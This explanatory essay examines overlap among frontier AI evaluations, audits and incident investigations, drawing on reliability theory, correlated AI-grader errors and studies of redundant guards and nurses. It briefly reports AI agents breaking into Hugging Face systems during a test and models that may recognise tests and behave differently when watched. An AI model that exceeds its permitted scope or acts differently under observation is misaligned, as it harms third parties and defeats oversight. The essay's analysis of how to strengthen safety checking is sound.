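# Overlap and coordination in AI safety evaluation and incident investigation

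## Who checks frontier AI, and what counts as overlap?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems. Several parties test the same model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards before and after its release, and several may investigate the same event when something goes wrong. Overlap occurs when two or more parties check the same system, claim or event. It sometimes catches mistakes that a single checker would miss, but it can also take up money, staff and time without revealing anything new.

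### The parties

A developer's own safety teams are the first to see a model. They test it during and after training, build its safeguards and write the system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests and protections. They usually have deeper access to the model than outsiders do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, describes internal testers who could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies they were trying to defeat.

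Two government institutes do much of the official testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests models before and after release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents these tests as independent verification of companies' claims. The institute declined to certify any system as safe because it thought the science was too young. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both institutes work by agreement with the developers.

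Regulators use legal powers to oversee AI companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The United States has no single federal AI regulator, but bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies under general consumer law, and California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier developers.

Outside government, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all began as non-profit research groups. METR measures what AI systems can do when they work alone on long tasks, Apollo tests for deception and sabotage, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Commercial testers include Irregular, which specialises in testing models' hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which sells automated attacks on AI systems. Few organisations yet audit AI companies the way accountants audit finances. Brundage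 and colleagues want an industry of such auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, and consider growing it quickly without losing quality to be among the most urgent problems.

### Evaluation, audit and incident investigation

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. An audit checks whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard, which requires non-public information. An incident investigation establishes what happened in a harmful or unauthorised event, and why.

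A single episode can call for an investigation, an evaluation and an audit. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to reconstruct how the break-in happened. OpenAI then built an evaluation around the same sort of task. It gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, extremely hard hacking problems, planted an easier target outside the permitted area, and watched whether the model attacked it. The company also announced that it now uses software tools to monitor all of Astra's work. An auditor would check that claim against system records and staff interviews.

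People mix these words up, which matters because each implies different commitments. METR once had to explain that it had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude but had not "audited" either. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect the release decision. It did not think it had enough access even for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the final version.

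An evaluation and an audit of the same model therefore seldom substitute for each other. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can come from a system the company uses only internally, or from poor governance around a model that passed its tests.

### Replication, triangulation and review

Parties who ask the same question can check one another in several ways. One is replication, in which another party runs the same test again. This catches errors in how the test was run, such as a wrong setting, a bug or a misreported score. OpenAI made such an error, and in September 2026 it corrected its published health-test scores for Astra after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. But replication doesn't catch flaws in the test's design, such as questions that measure the wrong thing, because it repeats them.

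Triangulation tests the same claim by a different method, so it can expose a flaw in a study's design. But disagreement between the results is harder to interpret. If one team finds a model honest in coding tasks and another finds it deceptive in simulated office work, one team may have made a mistake, or the model may behave differently in the two settings.

In a review, one party examines another's evidence and reasoning without repeating the test. A reviewer can spot a conclusion that the data do not support, usually with far fewer resources than repeating the test would take. Whether the reviewer can also spot bad data depends on how much of the raw material the first party shares.

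### Overlap and duplication

The best-known terms for wasted effort come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, which has tracked the problem across federal programmes since 2011. GAO defines fragmentation as more than one agency working in the same broad area of national need when they could serve the public better. Overlap occurs when agencies or programmes have similar goals, pursue them through similar activities, or serve similar people. Duplication occurs when two or more agencies or programmes do the same things or provide the same services to the same people.

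GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) has cases close to each. Two health agencies share oversight of organ transplantation, which GAO treats as fragmentation. Thirteen agencies, including the FBI, run overlapping efforts against consumer scams. Departments that each maintain their own payroll or travel services risk duplicating them. GAO favours fewer payroll providers, but it did not ask any of the thirteen agencies to stop fighting scams. Instead, it recommended that the FBI lead a common strategy and work with two other agencies on better data and a single estimate of the number of victims. GAO also grants that a complex or very large task may justify several agencies in one area.

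GAO sorts programmes by what they do, which is enough for payroll but fits verification less well. A second laboratory that reruns a test does the same thing for the same readers, which looks like duplication in GAO's sense, even though the purpose of a replication is to repeat the test. For checks on AI, it works better to define duplication more narrowly, as overlap in which the later check could not have changed anyone's conclusion or behaviour.

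The words "could not have" mean that a second test is not duplication merely because it agreed with the first, since it might have disagreed. A test can also be useful without overturning a conclusion, because a developer who expects an outsider to rerun its evaluation has a reason to report the first run carefully. Clear cases of duplication include a second team running the same recorded answers through the same scoring program, or a report arriving after the only decision it could have informed.

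### Two kinds of independence

Whether a second check can change anything depends a good deal on its independence, which can be statistical or organisational. Two checks are statistically independent if errors in one do not make errors in the other more likely. A checker is organisationally independent if its funding, access and right to publish do not depend on the party it checks.

A university group with its own grant, ordinary public access to a model and complete freedom to publish would be organisationally independent of OpenAI. But it might test the model with the same 322 virology questions that OpenAI uses, written by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Any mistakes in the answer key would then affect both scores, and agreement between the scores would look more reassuring than it should.

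METR's early work was roughly the opposite. Developers supplied the access and some computing credits, and controlled what METR could disclose. But METR used its own test methods, so there was no particular reason for a bug in a developer's test to reappear in METR's. A company can even pursue statistical independence internally. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that screen its answers, to make the two safeguards less likely to fail together.

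Organisational independence also involves more than money and the right to publish. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. An evaluator may be free to publish whatever it likes but still rely on computing resources that somebody else can withdraw. They also found that, in joint tests run by an international network of government AI institutes, Kenya's institute had designed tasks but had no documented part in running the models, while the EU AI Office had run tests that others designed. The number of institutes named on a joint report is therefore a poor guide to how many independent checks took place.

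### One model and its testers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of how these categories apply. OpenAI ran its own tests in every area below, so each external check overlaps with at least one internal check.

| Outside tester | What it tested | Version or stage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Conduct in simulated hacking exercises and simulated AI safety research; how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning | No stage given | Triangulation with OpenAI and Apollo on harmful tendencies |
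| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage, in six test environments | Near-final version, over three days | Triangulation with OpenAI and UK AISI |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusal of dangerous requests | Pre-release versions, plus versions with safeguards | Apparent replication of OpenAI's virology test; triangulation elsewhere |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws | No stage given | Triangulation with OpenAI's own hacking tests |
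| Gray Swan | Prompt injection: hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | Version with safeguards on; no date given | Triangulation with OpenAI's automated attacks |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks: prompts that get round safeguards | Special testing interface; no date given | Overlap with OpenAI and one another, type unclear |

The developer compiled the list, and a system card doesn't have to name every outside tester. Some testers publish their own accounts separately, such as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

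The virology row is the closest to a plain replication, but the two runs treated refusals differently. OpenAI counted a refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate, while SecureBio left refused questions out. Whether the second run was duplication depends on which conclusion it was meant to check. It was not duplication as a check on OpenAI's reported score, because it could have exposed a mistake in that score. It was much less likely to change the model's risk category, because OpenAI had already put the preceding model in the "High" category for biology and would have needed strong evidence to place a more capable successor lower.

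The jailbreak testing was also set up to allow another kind of overlap, replication by the developer. OpenAI asked the testers to submit records of their attacks so that its own staff could reproduce what they found. The company also asked selected outsiders to review its biological threat scenarios.

The tests for deception and other harmful tendencies look like the strongest example of triangulation, with three organisations and several methods, but they all rely heavily on simulated situations. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better, or just differently, than it would in real use. Both UK AISI and Apollo gave similar warnings about their Astra results. Adding a fourth simulation would not remove this weakness, which is an example of what engineers call a common-cause failure, where one fault defeats several checks at once.

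### The dispute over repeated checks

One argument against repeating tests is that expert time is scarce. AISI estimated in its early account that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, and that the deepest tests, with full expert attacks on the model, can take several. Developers often want results before a release date, so AISI preferred areas that would "not be duplicative to efforts elsewhere". Evaluators still face this time pressure. On Astra, Apollo had three days, and UK AISI could not complete part of its planned work on monitoring. An expert who repeats a colleague's test has less time for risks that nobody has tested. Repetition also creates work for developers, because every outside group needs a copy of the model or a secure connection to one, staff to answer its questions, and a contract, which Brundage and colleagues note the two sides usually draw up from scratch.

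Others think that one check, especially the developer's own, barely counts as a check. Brundage and colleagues compare developers' self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", and add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication even of the outside assessments they permit. AISI wanted to avoid duplication but also saw great value in having many parties work on the same problem from different angles, and these two views are compatible if the angles really do differ.

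I would not call the disagreement a misunderstanding, though, because it has consequences for particular tests.

 

In April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5, and that external testers had confirmed the fix in simulated attack campaigns run by OpenAI. UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. UK AISI's test would have checked the same safeguards that the external testers had already attacked for OpenAI, so a planner who cut every repeated test to save scarce experts' time would have cut this one too.

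## When does a second check catch what the first missed?

Repeating another team's attack on a model, as UK AISI would have done with GPT-5.5, is useful mainly when the second team tends to find weaknesses that the first overlooks.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping units can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts, because one unit can notice or make up for another's failure. He was opposing the common view in public administration that duplication is waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post on American military procurement, applies his argument to rocket launches. By its figures, the Department of Defense was paying over $400 million for the average launch, and had little way of knowing this was too much until SpaceX offered launches to low Earth orbit for under $100 million.

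Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book on redundancy in government. Farnam Street, a blog on decision-making, quotes his example of a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails in one emergency stop out of ten and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one stop out of a hundred. But if the two circuits draw on the same reservoir of brake fluid, one leak can disable both.

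### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two safety checks each miss 30% of the serious faults in an AI model. If they miss faults independently of each other, 9% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3) get past both checks. The second check then catches 70% of the faults the first missed.

Now suppose that half the faults are easy to find and half are hard. Each check misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, so each still misses 30% overall. Both checks miss 1% of the easy faults (0.1 × 0.1) and 25% of the hard ones (0.5 × 0.5), which averages 13%. The second check now catches only 57% of what the first missed. It does worse because most of the faults that the first check misses are hard (25 of every 30), and the second check finds only half of the hard ones.

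Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, worked out the general rule. They were writing about separately written computer programs that fail on the same input, but their result carries over to checks that miss the same fault:

P(both miss) = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

Here x is a particular fault, and θ(x) is its difficulty, the probability that a check would miss it if the check were picked at random from all those competent teams might have designed. X is a fault picked at random. E[θ(X)] is the average difficulty across faults, and Var[θ(X)] is the variance, the average squared distance from that average. In the example, the average difficulty is 0.3, which gives 0.09 when squared. Every fault's difficulty is 0.2 away from the average, so the variance is 0.04, and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

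Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams work separately, so if each check misses a given fault x with probability θ(x), both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all faults gives E[θ(X)²], which equals the square of the average, E[θ(X)]², plus the variance of θ(X).

A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions two checks of the same kind never do better than they would if their misses were statistically independent. They do equally well only if every fault that can occur is equally hard to find. Two organisationally independent teams that never communicate can therefore still miss many of the same faults.

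At the extreme, the second check is an exact copy of the first. The method then always catches some faults and always misses the rest, and the 30% that it misses have a difficulty of 1. The variance in difficulty is 0.21, and both checks miss the same 30% of faults, so the second finds nothing new.

Assuming that two checks fail independently leads to a much larger error when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which an average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, a pair would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example, they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures fall on a few difficult inputs. The same problem is likely to affect tests for rare but catastrophic behaviour in AI models. If two tests each miss one dangerous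 behaviour in a thousand, the chance that both miss it is likely to be higher than one in a million.

### Checks with different blind spots

A second team can do better by using a different method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the formula to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every fault:

P(both miss) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)]

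θA(x) is the probability that a check using method A misses fault x, and θB(x) is the same for method B. Cov is the covariance. To calculate it, take each fault's difficulty for A minus A's average, multiply by its difficulty for B minus B's average, and average the results over all faults. The covariance is positive when the same faults tend to be hard for both methods, and negative when faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

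Suppose the second team's method works best on the faults that the first method often misses. It misses only 10% of those, but 50% of the faults that the first usually catches. Each method still misses 30% overall, but the faults that get past both are now only 5% of each group (0.1 × 0.5), and therefore 5% of the total. If the misses were independent, 9% would get past both (0.3 × 0.3), and the covariance of −0.04 lowers that to 5%. The second check catches 83% of the faults the first missed.

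Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They cite one experiment that produced it but call the experiment contrived. Measuring the covariance properly also takes many checks of each kind, which nobody has outside an experiment.

Using different methods can help even without a negative covariance. If two methods are equally good on average, using one of each should leave fewer joint misses than using either twice, even when many of the same faults are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, with five checks to divide among three equally good methods, it is better to use them two, two and one times than three, one and one. This holds when a single detection is enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out that mixing methods can make the outcome worse when a majority must agree.

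A different method also has to be reasonably good. Suppose the second team's method misses 90% of the easy faults and 40% of the hard ones. Together, the two methods miss 14.5% of the faults, slightly more than the 13% missed by using the better method twice, even though the negative covariance suggests that they complement each other. An unusual approach is therefore a weak reason to choose an evaluator whose tests seldom find anything.

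### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. In the 1980s, reliability estimates for these systems relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson suspected that they would not in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), because people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone.

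Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases. Each program gave 241 results per case, which they compared with those of a heavily tested reference program.

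Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

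Using students from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. In the early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The student with the most experience in this sort of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

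Knight and Leveson warned that results from one small program might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. More encouragingly, Littlewood and colleagues note that when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took the majority result, the average group was about ten times more reliable than the average single program. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

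Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

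Both experiments used the same specification, but the researchers explained the shared mistakes differently. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was clear, and blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and of how computers round numbers. The AI result matters for evaluation because evaluators also often start from the same description, in their case of what a dangerous model would do. If that description leaves something out, tests built on it are likely to leave it out too.

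### The cost in false alarms

The arithmetic so far covers only the faults that checks miss. Checks also report faults that do not exist, perhaps because a scoring program has a bug or a tester has misread a model's joke as a threat. Each false alarm takes staff time and may delay a release.

Suppose that each check raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong, and that the two checks' false alarms are independent. A company that acts whenever either check flags a fault gets a false alarm in 9.75% of those cases (1 − 0.95²). If it acts only when both checks flag a fault, false alarms fall to 0.25% (0.05²), but it overlooks every fault that either check misses. If the misses are also independent, it overlooks 51% of faults (1 − 0.7²), compared with 30% for one check alone.

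| When the company acts | Faults missed if the checks' misses are unrelated | Faults missed if both find the same faults hard | Faults missed if each finds easy what the other finds hard | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one check alone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| If either check flags a fault | 9% | 13% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Only if both checks flag it | 51% | 47% | 55% | 0.25% |

Two checks with different blind spots are the best choice when a warning from either is enough to prompt action, but the worst when both must agree, because a problem that only one of them finds is then ignored. A developer that commissions several outside tests should therefore decide in advance how many must report a problem before it acts.

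False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible problems are real, and two checks make unrelated errors. Each check alone finds 14 of the real problems and raises 49 false alarms. Acting on anything either check flags finds about 18 real problems and raises about 96 false alarms, so the second check adds about four real problems and 47 false alarms.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied a similar trade-off among decision-makers who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. If a project needs approval at every level of a hierarchy, fewer bad projects get through, but fewer good ones do too.

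Some systems have a separate response for when two checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red if two programs gave different results, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnected itself after a continued disagreement. Both worked because stopping was safe. Evaluators can similarly review each disagreement before anyone acts on it. Among the 1,000 possible problems, the two checks would agree on about ten real ones and disagree on about eight other real ones and 93 false alarms. Reviewing those 101 disagreements might take a good deal of work, but much less than a third full test, and a good reviewer could recover most of the eight real problems without acting on the false alarms.

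### Why AI evaluators may miss the same faults

All these calculations assume that a checker works as hard alongside others as it would alone, which is not always true. They also depend on which faults are hard for every checker to find. In AI evaluation, several features of the work could make the same faults hard for most outside testers to find, but the effect of these features on how often testers miss the same faults is inferred from the theory, not measured.

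Two checks can miss the same problem if they share a benchmark, and OpenAI and SecureBio both used the same virology questions on GPT-6 Astra. Shared tests can also make safeguards more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and repairing each version of a program makes it more reliable but may also leave the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 entry tests so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. If several AI developers repair their models against one public set of jailbreaks, the remaining weaknesses will tend to be ones the set doesn't cover, and an evaluator who uses the same set will miss them too.

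Restricted access can have an even stronger effect. Suppose 10% of a model's serious faults appear only after further training of the kind that METR could not do on GPT-4, and no outsider has permission to do it. Every outside check will then miss those faults, no matter how many groups run one. One group with deeper access would be more valuable than several with the usual access.

Short test windows can also lead evaluators to miss the same faults, even if their methods differ. Some faults take weeks to find, and each evaluator may have only a few days, as Apollo had with Astra. In such cases, giving one evaluator a month could reveal more than giving ten evaluators three days each, even though the total time is the same.

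What the first check missed is hardest to catch when the model can recognise tests, a problem UK AISI and Apollo both warned of with Astra. A second check then helps only if some of its scenarios are realistic enough to pass for real use, or if it uses a method that works even when the model can recognise tests, such as studying records of the model's real use.

### AI graders that err alike

The best measurements of shared error are of AI graders. A modern evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, and evaluators often use a language model to judge them. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model when it analysed the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. If two evaluators collect different evidence but their AI graders make the same mistakes, their conclusions are less independent.

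*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often over 350 models made the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the official key, but the agreement would mislead a panel of graders either way.

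Models from the same company shared more errors, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among more capable models, using a different measure of similarity. Using a grader from another company therefore helps, but less than one might hope, and choosing the best available models may make their errors more similar.

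Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The grader gave weaker models scores that were too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Some graders inflated scores even more for models from their own company. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. This is a problem for frontier evaluation, where the model under test may be more capable than any available grader.

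A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into an effective number of graders:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of graders, and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The panel counts as n graders if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and as one grader if they all make the same errors (r = 1).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If that correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong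 on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Still, Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved.

Newer studies have found much the same loss. *SynthAVE (2026)*, a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as graders, which were worth about 2.6 independent graders. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* reports a somewhat better result for ten openly available models, which had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt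 style or random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

The studies differ on whether a panel does better than the best single grader. In Kohli's tests, the best single grader matched or beat the full panel, once by more than six percentage points. In the *SynthAVE* study, the panel beat every single grader. This may be because a majority vote helps when the graders are about equally good, but does worse than a grader that is much better than the rest. An evaluator needs a set of trustworthy answers to know which grader is best, and may not have such a set for a new kind of dangerous behaviour. A panel is then a sensible precaution, as long as nobody counts its votes as separate pieces of evidence.

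None of these studies asked the graders to spot sabotage or deception in long transcripts, and the correlations could be higher or lower on that task. An evaluator can measure them by having experts grade a sample of transcripts by hand. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors against known answers separately for each model it grades. The sample should include transcripts on which all the AI graders agree, because an evaluator who sends experts only the disagreements will miss the errors that all the graders make. Unanimous verdicts in Kohli's main test were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together.

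## Can adding checkers make checking worse?

The arithmetic of two checks assumes that each works as hard alongside the other as it would alone. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). The United States had hurried to post more guards at nuclear power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

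One of his concerns was common-cause failure, which he called common-mode error, where the added part itself introduces the fault. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying when the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a guard added at a nuclear site could secretly work for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being such an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Testing AI systems can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

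Sagan also expected guards to be less careful when they know that others are on duty. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 reviewers had failed to notice the apparent cause, a set of switches installed upside down, and Norman thinks they relied on one another. But the crash alone doesn't show this, because the reviewers may instead have shared a blind spot, for instance by working from the same drawings.

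Sagan's remaining concern was overcompensation. Managers who feel well protected may take on more risk, by opening more dangerous facilities or running existing ones harder, until the extra guards no longer make them safer.

### How much slacking cancels a second check

Sagan illustrated shirking with invented figures. One guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards everyone's effectiveness is zero. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The table gives the combined effectiveness, assuming that the guards' failures are independent and that one successful guard is enough.

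| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's figures, a second guard helps, and the harm starts with the third. Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think individual effort falls to zero after a handful of guards. He adds that having more guards can improve performance. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. It could also post guards in pairs so that no insider works alone.

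Bunn knew of no public data on how strong any of these effects are. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, though guards who know they are being tested may slack off less than usual. He pointed out that Sagan had not advised against hiring more guards.

A similar calculation shows how much less careful safety checkers can become before adding a second check makes things worse. If a single check misses 30% of serious faults, two checks that miss faults independently will together miss fewer as long as each misses less than about 55% (0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.3). That limit is lower if the two checks tend to miss the same faults. If they always miss the same faults, any increase above 30% makes two checks worse than one.

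How far people slacken depends on their incentives. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team whose members all suffer the same penalty if a fault gets past everyone. Each member chooses how carefully to look, and so minimises:

p × m × q^(n − 1) × B + c(m)

Here p is the probability of a fault, m is the member's own chance of missing it, q is each other member's chance of doing so, n is the size of the team, and B is the penalty. The last term, c(m), is the effort of staying alert enough to keep the member's chance of a miss down to m. As the team grows, someone else is more likely to catch the fault, so each member gains less from staying alert and relaxes.

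Cheng proved that a larger team is still more reliable overall if slackening quickly relieves the strain of staying alert, because each member then slackens only a little. Specifically, a 1% rise in m must cut the marginal strain of staying alert by more than 1%. If the cut is smaller than 1%, the larger team misses more faults than the smaller one.

A possible remedy, based on the formula, is to penalize each member for every fault it personally misses, even if a colleague catches it. The first part of the expression then becomes p × m × B, which does not depend on the size of the team, so adding members gives nobody a reason to relax. Someone would have to record each checker's findings separately.

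Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms at a site that has eight guards and needs ten. Only the insider threat lowers security without help from the other two. Management can properly supervise about ten guards, so infiltration gets easier as the force grows beyond that number, and officials respond to each fall in security by hiring more guards.

Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the site less secure in the long run, because officials kept hiring until they reached their target. By the simulation's figures, though, going from 10 guards to 12 would cut their combined strength from 10 to 8.4, and raising it to 11 would take 20 guards. Overcompensation alone did no damage either, though over a longer period managers kept opening risky facilities until even weak attackers became a serious threat. When supervision grew along with the guard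 force, security reached its target and stayed there. Ghaffarzadegan chose the figures, so the simulation shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but not how common these problems are.

### Agencies that leave the work to one another

Government agencies can shirk too, and they may disagree with the politicians who assign their tasks. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy aims and choose how much effort to make or which policy to follow, whereas earlier theories treated their behaviour as fixed.

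A second agency can help the leader when the agencies do not share the leader's aims. It helps less if even one agency has aims close to the leader's. Several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each leaves the work to the others. A leader who can take the task away from a disappointing agency may not need a second one.

By this logic, a government that distrusts AI developers' own tests has a good reason to want another tester, but less reason to set up a second institute if the first already shares its aims. Ting's model is about motives, though, and a second institute might still be worthwhile if its methods find faults that the first institute misses.

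The bodies that pay for oversight can also wait for one another to do the checking. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* considers several legislative overseers of one agency. Oversight is costly, and whatever one overseer learns, the others learn too, so at some levels of cost they collectively do less checking than would serve their joint interests. Governments could have the same incentive to wait with AI models sold worldwide, since when one country's institute publishes a test, all the others can use the results for free.

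### The second nurse

Medical researchers have measured what happens when people check one another's work. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as her own answer.

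In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Most nurses carried out the double-checks that the rules required, but these were rarely independent. They found that, compared with a check by one nurse, "primed" double-checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, neither reduced errors nor made them less serious. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

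In Westbrook and colleagues' study, double-checks were associated with fewer and less serious errors when nurses did them without being required to. A nurse who asks a colleague for help may be worried about a particular dose, so both are likely to pay attention. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and these two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

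The rest of the evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three found that double-checking reduced errors, and none found that it reduced harm to patients. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that preventing so few errors mattered clinically.

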